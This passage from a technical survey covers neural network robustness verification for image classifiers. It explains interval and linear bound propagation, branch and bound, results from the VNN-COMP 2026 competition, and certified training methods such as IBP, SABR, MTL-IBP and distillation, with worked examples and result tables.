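Loose bounds lower certified accuracy by the fraction of test inputs whose margins lie between the true loss and the computed loss. At ε = 0.1 in the example, the true loss is 0.2 and IBP's is 0.4 wherever both neurons stay active. Suppose there are five test inputs with x2 = 0 and x1 = 0.75, 0.85, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.2, and "positive" is correct for all of them. Their margins are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The network classifies all five correctly, and four are robust because their margins exceed 0.2, so true robust accuracy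 is 80%. IBP certifies only the three with margins above 0.4, so certified accuracy is 60%.

For a real network, the true robust accuracy (80% in the example) is usually unknown, and an attack gives an upper bound on it. A good attack on the example lowers x1 by 0.1, which flips the prediction for the first input and leaves an accuracy of 80%. A poor attack that changes only x2 can't lower the output for any of the five inputs, so accuracy stays at 100%. The gap to certified accuracy is 20 points with the good attack and 40 with the poor one, although IBP's bounds are equally loose in both cases.

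When an exact solver finishes, its result shows how much of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from loose bounds and how much from missed attacks. Salman and colleagues report the figures needed to do this for a small digit classifier trained for verification. At ε = 0.1, a fast linear relaxation certified 81.68% of the test images, the exact robust accuracy was 85.55%, and accuracy under attack was 86.61%. Loose bounds therefore caused 3.87 points of the 4.93-point gap, and missed attacks caused the other 1.06.

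### The 22 CPU-year experiment

That comparison was part of a larger experiment in 2019. Researchers had by then published many linear relaxations, and Salman and colleagues showed that these methods fit a common framework, in which the verifier relaxes each activation separately. For ReLU networks, the tightest relaxation in this framework is the triangle relaxation. Some verifiers instead work on the dual problem, which replaces the network's constraints with penalties and optimises the penalties. Salman and colleagues proved that this approach cannot give tighter bounds than the best relaxation in the framework.

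Each triangle depends on its neuron's interval [l, u], so computing that limit required tight intervals; loose ones would have given a weaker bound. The researchers' method, LP-ALL, works through the layers in order and solves two linear programs for each hidden neuron, one for each end of its interval. It then solves one more linear program for each rival class. The experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

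The table gives results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most reduces the margin and then returns it to the box. The exact solver was limited to one hour per image. Where it ran out of time, the table gives the range that remained possible.

| Training | ε | Fast relaxation | LP-ALL | Exact solver | Under attack |
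|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 64.89% | 73.59% | 86.52–89.84% | 89.94% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33–79.57% | 79.63% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63–83.75% | 84.14% |
| For verification | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

The first row is the most informative because the exact solver determined whether nearly all the images were robust. At least 86.52% were, but LP-ALL certified only 73.59%. So for at least 12.9% of the images, the prediction was robust but no single-neuron relaxation could prove it. LP-ALL's extra computation gained about 9 points over the fast method. In the next two rows, the exact solver left many more images undecided, so it is less certain how much of the gap comes from loose bounds and how much from weak attacks. LP-ALL still certified at least 17 points less than the exact solver did.

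A separate test measured certified radii on ten images from each dataset, because LP-ALL was so slow. On MNIST, the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with normal or attack-based training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained for verification. On CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2 for all models. These factors include the attack's error, but LP-ALL again improved only slightly on the fast relaxation.

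Salman and colleagues called the limit a convex relaxation barrier. It applies to verifiers that relax one neuron at a time and don't split the problem. Verifiers that constrain several neurons jointly can exceed it, though the impossibility theorems for layerwise relaxations apply to them too. Much of the progress since has come from describing the input set more accurately or from splitting the problem.

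### How the gap grows with the radius

A relaxation can be nearly exact at one radius and useless at a radius ten times larger. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, tested this on ten MNIST images by comparing computed lower bounds on the margin with the true minimum from an exact solver. The table gives the average gap and, in brackets, the gap as a multiple of the true minimum's absolute value. CROWN-IBP is a hybrid that needs less computation because it uses IBP for the hidden neurons and linear relaxation only for the output.

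| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 2.57 (0.38) | 68.01 (9.69) |
| CROWN | 0.47 (0.07) | 42.73 (5.75) |
| α-CROWN | 0.47 (0.07) | 35.53 (5.02) |

The figures in brackets bear directly on certification. When the true minimum is positive, the certificate succeeds exactly when the gap is smaller than that minimum, so the relative gap has to be below 1. At ε = 0.01, a relative gap of 0.07 leaves 93% of the worst-case margin intact. At ε = 0.1, a relative gap of 5 would put the bound at minus four times the true margin. (These are averages, so they don't give the number of images that lost their certificate.)

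Making the radius ten times larger made α-CROWN's gap 76 times larger. This is probably because a larger box makes more neurons unstable and also widens the interval of each unstable neuron, which increases its error. Tuning the slopes made almost no difference at the small radius but reduced the gap by 17% at the large one.

E-Globe's own contribution is a way to find upper bounds on the true minimum margin. It searches for low-margin inputs by writing each ReLU's input v as p - q, where p and q are at least 0 and their product is 0. This forces p to equal ReLU(v), so every solution corresponds to an actual input, and its margin is a valid upper bound. On 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.03, this bound was on average 0.003 above the true minimum, while PGD's average error was 0.204 on the images where it returned a bound. With an upper bound this accurate, almost all of the remaining gap comes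 from the looseness of the lower bound.

### Perturbations that don't fill a box

In the perturbations so far, each coordinate could change independently. If the limit is instead on straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm), the allowed inputs form a ball, and changing one pixel leaves less room to change the others. Bound propagation computes its linear bounds for a box around the ball. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the factor is about 55.

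Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, correct for this. One of their examples is the function -ReLU(x1) - ReLU(x2) on the disk of radius 1 around (0, 0). Since ReLU(v) = (v + |v|)/2, the function equals

-(x1 + x2)/2 - (|x1| + |x2|)/2.

On the square that encloses the disk, |x1| + |x2| can reach 2, so ordinary relaxation replaces the second term with -1. On the disk, the sum is at most √2, so the constant can be -0.71 instead. The first term is at least -0.71 on the disk, so the ordinary bound is -1.71 and the corrected bound is -1.41, the true minimum. With n inputs, the sum of absolute values is at most n on the box and √n on the ball, so the constant can improve by a factor of up to √n.

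The correction comes from semidefinite programming (SDP), a kind of convex optimisation that includes the products of neuron values. Full SDP verifiers use a matrix with n² entries for a layer of n neurons, and their running time grows roughly with the cube of n. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes that α-CROWN finds and improves only the constants, which adds one tunable parameter per layer.

Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks on 200 images each, and three of these networks show the range of results. "Best with splitting" is the highest certified accuracy among three branch-and-bound verifiers.

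| Network | ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | Best with splitting | SDP-CROWN | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 1.5% | 41% | 32.5% | 54% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 0% | 19.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 2.5% | 6% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

The large network has 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, and SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on it. α-CROWN's 2.5% is almost no evidence of how robust that network is, because multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers, a much cruder method, certified 47.5%. The comparison favours Lipschitz methods, though, because the researchers had retrained all nine networks to have small Lipschitz constants so that there would be some robustness to certify.

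SDP-CROWN was still loose on the fully connected network. A full SDP verifier certified 53% of the images, almost all of those that survived the attack, but took about 0.3 hours per image. LP-ALL certified 9%, so the single-neuron barrier reduces the share of certified images even more here than it did for boxes.

A box does not work for few-pixel attacks, which can change up to t pixels, each to any allowed value. These are called ℓ0 attacks because the ℓ0 norm counts the changed entries. Any pixel may be among the t, so the smallest box that encloses all the attacked images contains every possible image, and no useful classifier gives the same answer on all of them. Checking each choice of pixels separately takes a lot of computation, because a 784-pixel digit image has about 80 million sets of three pixels.

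*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) derives the smallest convex set that contains all these images. The set is the intersection of the box with a stretched ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the changes after each is divided by the largest change possible in its direction. A linear function has the same minimum on this set as on the images themselves. The verifier can compute this minimum easily by finding how much each pixel could lower the function by itself, then subtracting the t largest reductions from the function's value at the unperturbed image.

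Suppose six pixels could lower a linear bound on the margin by 5, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and an attacker may change two of them. The exact worst-case loss is 5 + 3 = 8. The box allows all six changes and gives 14. The stretched ℓ1 ball alone allows the best change to count twice and gives 10. If the bound starts at 9, only the exact calculation certifies the prediction. When there are many pixels, the ball has almost the same volume as its intersection with the box, so sets of nearly equal volume can still give clearly different bounds.

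Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added their calculation to CoVerD, a complete verifier for few-pixel attacks. CoVerD then ran 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks. A complete verifier still reaches the same answer with looser bounds, but it takes longer.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides the problem until the bounds are tight enough. The running example needs it on the input (0, 0) at ε = 0.6. The output there is at most 1.2, so the "negative" decision is safe, but linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 3ε = 1.8, above the threshold of 1.4. Both neurons are unstable because their inputs range from -1.2 to 1.2.

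Splitting on the sign of the first neuron's input, x1 + x2, gives two cases. If the input is negative or zero, the first ReLU returns 0 and the second can't exceed 1.2, so this case is proved. If the input is positive, the first ReLU returns x1 + x2 exactly. Adding the second neuron's chord gives an upper bound of 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.6, which can reach 1.8, so this case needs another split.

The verifier then splits on the sign of x1 - x2. If it is negative or zero, y = x1 + x2, which is at most 1.2. If it is positive, y = 2·x1, which is also at most 1.2. The output y is now below 1.4 in every case, so the decision is certified. The verifier computed five bounds, one for the whole box and four after splits.

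Each split fixes one ReLU and removes its relaxation error, so the method always finishes, but with k unstable neurons it may have to examine 2^k cases. The method depends on settling cases before every neuron is fixed, and looser bounds settle fewer cases early. In the example, settling one case early saved a split, but settling a case with 60 unstable neurons left can avoid up to 2^60 smaller cases.

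The order of the splits also matters. E-Globe prioritizes splits that agree with the on-off pattern at the worst input it has found so far. On one difficult image, this raised the lower bound faster than a standard rule did, most visibly after about 200 rounds. The upper bound on that image was close to the true minimum from the start, so nearly all the progress came from the lower bound.

Another option is to give the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, with one yes-or-no variable for each unstable ReLU. In Li and colleagues' tests on 100 CIFAR-10 images, solving time rose almost exponentially with the number of these variables, and many runs hit the 2,500-second limit.

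With a time limit, even a complete verifier returns "unknown" on some inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with branch and bound. The test used six image classifiers trained for verification, with 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or about 5%.

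On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a seven-layer convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and verification timed out on another 6.58% of images. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with timeouts on 14.33%. If the networks were robust on every image that timed out, their certified accuracies would rise to 72.62% and 74.61%, reversing the order. So after 1,000 seconds per image, it is still unclear which network is more robust. The wider network's timeouts took more than 16 days of computing time.

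### What VNN-COMP 2026 solved

The competition's regular track in July 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. A verifier could solve a problem by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN came first with 3,164 solved, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

Several problems that were once hard are now routine. Ladner and colleagues recall that the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance problems originally took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those properties let only a few pixels change, so a large network isn't necessarily hard to verify.

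One entry, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes, because it runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without splitting. The table compares how many properties SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each proved. The last column counts problems for which α,β-CROWN found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
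|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 0 |
| ReLUSplitter | 120 | 28 | 96 | 0 |
| Object detector | 72 | 8 | 66 | 6 |
| Classifiers trained for verification | 60 | 0 | 27 | 22 |

Splitting was almost unnecessary for the malware classifiers, but for the sentence classifiers, α-CROWN's bounds alone proved fewer than half of the properties that hold. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because α,β-CROWN also uses extra constraints called cutting planes and ran on a GPU, while SuperSimple ran on a CPU.

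ReLUSplitter is a benchmark based on loose bounds. Given a network and a property, it rewrites the network so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it holds.

α,β-CROWN failed on 209 problems in the regular track, and 190 of them came from five image-classification benchmarks. Two small vision transformers at ε = 1/255 accounted for 77 and residual networks for CIFAR-100 for 40. The time limits were short, at about 100 seconds per problem for both, so some of these problems might fall to a longer run.

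These shares aren't certified accuracies, because the organisers chose many of the problems for their difficulty. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can verify. The benchmark of classifiers trained for verification includes 18 images on which α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds.

The transformer benchmark also shows how hard it is to check a "safe" verdict. The verifier ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while no other entry proved more than 123. ACT may be right, but a wrong "safe" verdict would probably go unnoticed because the benchmark leaves out images for which an attack finds a counterexample. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. α,β-CROWN had one answer marked incorrect, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples designed to catch such mistakes.

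### Narrower bounds that hold with some probability

Sampling can tighten the bounds further if the user accepts a weaker guarantee. PT-LiRPA, a probabilistic variant of linear relaxation, estimates the range of each hidden neuron from random inputs in the box and uses these narrower ranges to build its linear bounds. The final bounds are tighter but hold only with a stated probability, because the samples may miss the extreme values.

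If 4,600 random inputs all give a neuron a value of at least l, then with 99% confidence at most 0.1% of the box gives it a lower value. About 11,500 samples are enough to make 1,000 such statements hold together with the same confidence. This guarantee limits the share of the box where a neuron's value falls below l, but not how far below l it falls.

In high dimensions, estimates from random sampling can fall far below the true maximum. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 pixels, each of which can change by up to ε. Its true range extends 784ε in either direction. Random changes mostly cancel, so 10,000 samples typically reach only about 62ε. The estimated range is more than 12 times narrower than the true one, yet it contains the neuron's value for nearly every random input. An attacker would choose the inputs it misses, where all the pixels change in the same direction.

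SobolBox, an entry in VNN-COMP 2026, relied on samples in this way. It evaluates the network at many points, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and reports "safe" if the range of outputs it has found satisfies the property. According to the developer's description in Ladner and colleagues, these verdicts are high-confidence but unsound. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox reported 115 properties as safe without a recorded error. But on a benchmark of image generators with only five inputs, the organisers marked two of its 21 answers as incorrect.

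A probabilistic guarantee can be enough when the disturbance is random, as with sensor noise, and its distribution resembles the one used for sampling. It doesn't replace a sound bound against an attacker who searches for the worst input.

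## Training networks to have tight bounds, and what it costs

The methods so far try to bound a fixed network's outputs more tightly. Certified training instead changes the weights until bounds that are quick to compute, usually IBP's, are tight enough to prove robustness. The resulting networks are much easier to certify, but they make more mistakes on unperturbed inputs.

### Training on the worst outputs the bounds allow

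Ordinary training adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network scores the correct class poorly. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a decision with a single threshold is ln(1 + e^(-m)), where m is the margin in favour of the correct decision. With several classes, the sum inside the logarithm has one such exponential for each incorrect class.

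A robust network must have a low loss at the worst input in the box, but finding that input is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack, which is at most the worst-case loss. Certified training instead computes a loss from a sound lower bound on the margin, so the result is never below the worst-case loss. The table shows the difference for the example network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.1, assuming "positive" is the correct decision.

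| Where the margin comes from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed input | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| Attack that finds y = 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| True worst case | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| IBP's lower bound | 0.2 | 0.598 |

With one threshold, an IBP loss below ln 2 (about 0.693) means that the margin bound is positive, so the input is already certified.

### Raising ε from zero

At ε = 0, IBP's upper and lower bounds both equal the network's output, so the certified loss equals the ordinary loss. Training can therefore begin as ordinary training and become certified training as ε grows. It would not begin this way with a bounding method that left a gap between the bounds at ε = 0.

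Starting at the full ε often fails because IBP's bounds on an untrained network are so loose. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe how Gowal and colleagues dealt with this. Their loss is

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 - κ) × (IBP loss).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2, while ε rises from 0 to its final value. On CIFAR-10, the rise takes 150 epochs (passes through the training data). While ε is 0, the two losses are equal, so κ has no effect.

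Training is sensitive to the schedule for raising ε. When Morawiecki and colleagues raised ε 2.5 times faster on MNIST, to a final value of 0.4, training did not converge. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, a network trained with the original schedule soon classified about 80% of unperturbed test images correctly, but its certified accuracy stayed at zero for over 100 epochs. Adding the squared widths of every layer's box to the loss stabilized both runs.

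Current schedules are shorter. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) begin with a few epochs on the ordinary loss, then raise ε exponentially for the first quarter of the remaining ramp and linearly after that.

### Why IBP training raises tightness

To see what the IBP loss rewards, give the example network one adjustable weight c:

y = ReLU(x1 + c·x2) + ReLU(x1 - c·x2).

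The original network has c = 1. Near (1, 0) both neurons are active and the c terms cancel, so the output is 2·x1 for any c between 0 and 1. Its true range is 2 ± 2ε, but IBP returns 2 ± 2(1 + c)ε, so the tightness is 1/(1 + c).

At ε = 0.1, lowering c from 1 to 0 raises IBP's lower bound from 1.6 to 1.8. Gradient descent on the IBP loss therefore moves c towards 0, where the bounds are exact. Adversarial training does not move c this way, because c doesn't affect the output anywhere in the box.

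Training can also change the network's classifications at other inputs. At (0.5, 1), the original network returns 1.5, which it classifies as "positive". With c = 0, the output no longer depends on x2, so the network returns 1, which it classifies as "negative". If "positive" was correct, the same change that made the network easier to certify at (1, 0) made it wrong at (0.5, 1).

Mao and colleagues prove a general version for networks of linear layers. Under certain assumptions, a small gradient step on the extra loss that IBP adds at positive ε can't lower tightness. The main assumption is that changing the weights affects the true widths much less than the IBP widths. The example is an extreme case of this, since c affects only the IBP width.

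As tightness approaches 1, the network approaches propagation invariance, the sign condition under which IBP is exact. Under this condition, in a two-layer linear network without zero weights, two pixels that both raise the score for "cat" must either both raise or both lower the score for "dog".

A wider network can recover some of the lost accuracy. When Mao and colleagues widened a standard seven-layer network by a factor of two or four, certified accuracy rose in all but one of their comparisons. The gains were small. For example, one method improved from 62.84% to 63.28% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Among IBP-trained networks with 3 to 13 layers, extra depth helped only up to seven layers, where the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked.

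### Tightness and accuracy on CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues examined how much tightness a certifiable network needs by comparing five training methods on one four-layer convolutional network. They measured tightness locally at each input and certified predictions with a complete verifier.

| Training method | ε | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
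| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

COLT runs its attacks inside relaxations of the hidden layers and uses no IBP bounds. IBP-R adds a weak IBP penalty to adversarial training. SABR applies IBP to only part of the input box. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

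At ε = 2/255, all three of these methods certify more images than IBP does, though their bounds are much looser. IBP-R's bounds are about 30 times too wide, yet the verifier certifies 62.0% of the images because it can tighten the bounds by other means. At this radius, IBP training loses 18 points of accuracy by making the bounds tighter than necessary for the verifier.

At ε = 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a smaller network at many radii. High tightness reduced certified accuracy for ε up to 0.005 and increased it for ε of 0.01 or more. This is likely because a larger box makes more neurons unstable, which leaves the verifier with too many cases to split.

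### Why the loosest bounds often train the best networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training on CROWN's bounds gives worse certified networks than training on IBP's, even though CROWN's bounds are much tighter on an ordinary network. They trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The table's second column shows how tight each relaxation is on one ordinarily trained network, measured by the area under a plot of certified accuracy against ε. A larger area means a tighter relaxation.

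| Relaxation | Area | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP bounds start loose, but training on them can bring tightness close to 1. This explains how IBP can succeed, but not why tighter relaxations do worse.

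The comparison with hBox suggests that the problem lies in the search for good weights. hBox keeps exact formulas for stable neurons and uses intervals for unstable ones, so its bounds are never looser than IBP's. With the weights that give IBP its highest possible certified accuracy, hBox therefore certifies at least as many inputs. A perfect optimiser would do no worse with hBox than with IBP, so hBox's worse result must come from imperfect optimisation.

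Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties of the loss that make this search harder. One is discontinuity. Consider ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x in [-1, 1], where w is the weight to train. For w between -1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP returns 1. CROWN also returns 1 for w up to 0, where it uses the flat lower line. Just above 0, it switches to the line of slope 1 and its bound becomes w, so the bound drops from 1 to 0 as w crosses zero. The gradient just below zero is 0, so it doesn't indicate that the drop is near.

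The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. CROWN and Fast-Lin divide by u - l to get the slope of each chord, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials, and the degrees can multiply from layer to layer. With three affine layers of 100 neurons and ReLUs between them, the degree could reach 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

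### How far the explanation holds

Every relaxation that trained worse than IBP has at least one of these defects, but five relaxations are too few to show how much each defect matters. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair these defects, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and no modified relaxation beat IBP.

In a more controlled test, they loosened IBP before every ReLU, either smoothly or with jumps. The versions with jumps were always tighter than the smooth one. At one setting, the smooth version certified 80.0% of MNIST images, a version with few jumps 81.8%, and one with very many jumps 57.0%. The extra tightness can therefore make up for a few jumps, but many jumps are harmful.

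Smoothing the loss tests the explanation more directly. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to those weights. They prove that this average is continuous and differentiable even where the original loss jumps. In practice, they estimate its gradient by comparing losses at randomly changed weights. The table gives certified accuracies for a small convolutional network, all computed with the same complete verifier.

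| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

When both use smoothing, CROWN outperforms IBP in every row, as the explanation predicts. But smoothing makes IBP worse, probably because the estimated gradient is crude. Smoothed CROWN outperforms IBP with its ordinary gradient only at the two smaller radii. At ε = 8/255, smoothing doesn't help CROWN. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need IBP's stronger restrictions on the network, and they say it is unknown whether discontinuity and sensitivity are the only causes.

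The puzzle also doesn't appear in every setting. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN training with ordinary gradients reached 65.43% accuracy and 53.16% certified accuracy, compared with 54.92% and 45.36% for IBP. A form of smoothing that needs less computation, averaging gradients at two random perturbations of the weights, raised CROWN's figures to 67.88% and 54.91%. This form doesn't provably remove the effect of jumps, so its success is weaker evidence for the explanation. Balauca and colleagues could not use CROWN's bounds on the standard seven-layer network because they require too much computation.

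### SABR and MTL-IBP

The most successful methods keep IBP but reduce its influence. SABR runs an attack, then places a smaller box around the input the attack finds, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the original one. It computes the IBP loss only on the smaller box, whose radius is a fraction λ of ε. Setting λ = 1 gives IBP training, and λ = 0 gives adversarial training.

MTL-IBP uses the whole box but mixes two losses:

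(1 - α) × (attack loss) + α × (IBP loss).

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes both as expressive losses, meaning one parameter moves them continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss. A related method, CC-IBP, mixes the margins before computing the loss.

These losses aren't sound bounds on the worst-case loss. In the example at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 combines the attack loss of 0.474 with the IBP loss of 0.598 to get 0.486, which is below the true worst-case loss of 0.513. SABR can also underestimate the worst-case loss. If the attack finds (0.95, 0.05) and λ is 0.1, IBP's lower bound on the small box is 1.86, but the output falls to 1.8 elsewhere in the full box.

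A low training loss does not certify a network, so a separate sound verifier has to check the finished network on the full box. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) explains that IBP can easily verify a network trained purely on the IBP loss. Mixed methods became attractive because branch and bound can certify networks for which IBP's bounds are too loose.

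How much the verifier matters depends on the radius. Kaulen and colleagues list published results for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, incomplete verification certified 51.35% of images and complete verification certified 63.24%. At ε = 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. This fits Mao and colleagues' finding that training at larger radii produces networks with tighter bounds.

Mao and colleagues also varied λ in SABR on the seven-layer network at ε = 2/255. Lowering λ from 1 reduced tightness and improved both ordinary and certified accuracy until λ reached 0.4, where tightness fell below 0.5. Tightness depended mainly on the size of the small box, λε, and much less on ε itself.

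### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are accurate and resist attacks, but verifiers can rarely certify them. Two 2026 papers use such networks as teachers for student networks with the same architecture. The student learns partly from the teacher's outputs or internal values, a technique called distillation, while an IBP term in the training loss keeps it certifiable.

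De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss when the student's values before the last affine layer differ from the teacher's. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, averaged over six runs, it raised accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At ε = 8/255, accuracy rose from 54.13% to 55.18%, but the change in certified accuracy, from 34.89% to 35.05%, was within the variation between runs. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, at ε = 1/255, accuracy rose from 26.41% to 28.62% and certified accuracy from 13.56% to 14.12%.

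The students remain less accurate than their teachers. In one run at ε = 2/255, the teacher classified 88.23% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and the student 81.55%. But De Palma's verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 images for the teacher and 64.4% for the student.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, transfer the teacher's class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a measure of how far the student's probabilities on an attacked image are from the teacher's on the original. The ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. They suggest that this makes training smoother.

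With the same teacher and settings at ε = 2/255, AD-CERT had 79.21% accuracy and 65.20% certified accuracy, while CC-Dist had 81.04% and 59.80%. The 5.4-point gap in certified accuracy probably overstates AD-CERT's advantage, because the comparison used AD-CERT's own settings and CC-Dist had over 64% certified accuracy in De Palma's original experiments. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

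### Comparing methods fairly

Every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing methods at one combination of settings each can be misleading. Kaulen and colleagues instead compare Pareto fronts. A method's front contains the combinations for which no other combination improves one accuracy without lowering the other. They searched for each front with three automated runs of 100 trials, adjusting all the important settings together.

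Older methods performed better than their published results had shown. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% ordinary accuracy and 60.94% certified accuracy, where an earlier benchmark had reported 67.60% and 57.11%. The next table compares settings from the new fronts with the distillation results, giving ordinary accuracy and then certified accuracy in each cell. All the networks use the same seven-layer design. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

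| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, tuned | 69.18%, 55.99% | 50.98%, 35.35% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
| SABR, tuned | 80.15%, 64.44% | 54.93%, 34.96% | 40.61%, 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP, tuned | 79.87%, 64.54% | 54.18%, 35.27% | 39.75%, 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59%, 64.43% | 55.18%, 35.05% | 43.86%, 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |

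Careful tuning can matter as much as a new method. On TinyImageNet, tuned MTL-IBP certifies more images than either distillation method, although CC-Dist is about four points more accurate on unperturbed images. Kaulen and colleagues didn't include the distillation methods in their search, so it is unclear how much tuning would improve them.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the standard deviation reached 0.5 points when Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with different random seeds. They also chose their settings on the test images, a practice they call common but clearly problematic. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, every method had a worse front when they chose the settings on separate validation images instead. Published figures from settings chosen on test images therefore probably overstate performance on new images.

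Progress has been slowest at ε = 8/255. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% in 2018, and all five methods in the table certify between 34.96% and 35.84%, with plain IBP in the middle of that range. Melis and colleagues cite a higher figure of 40.39%, with an accuracy of 54.84%, for SortNet, which is not a ReLU network and whose design limits how fast its output can change. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.
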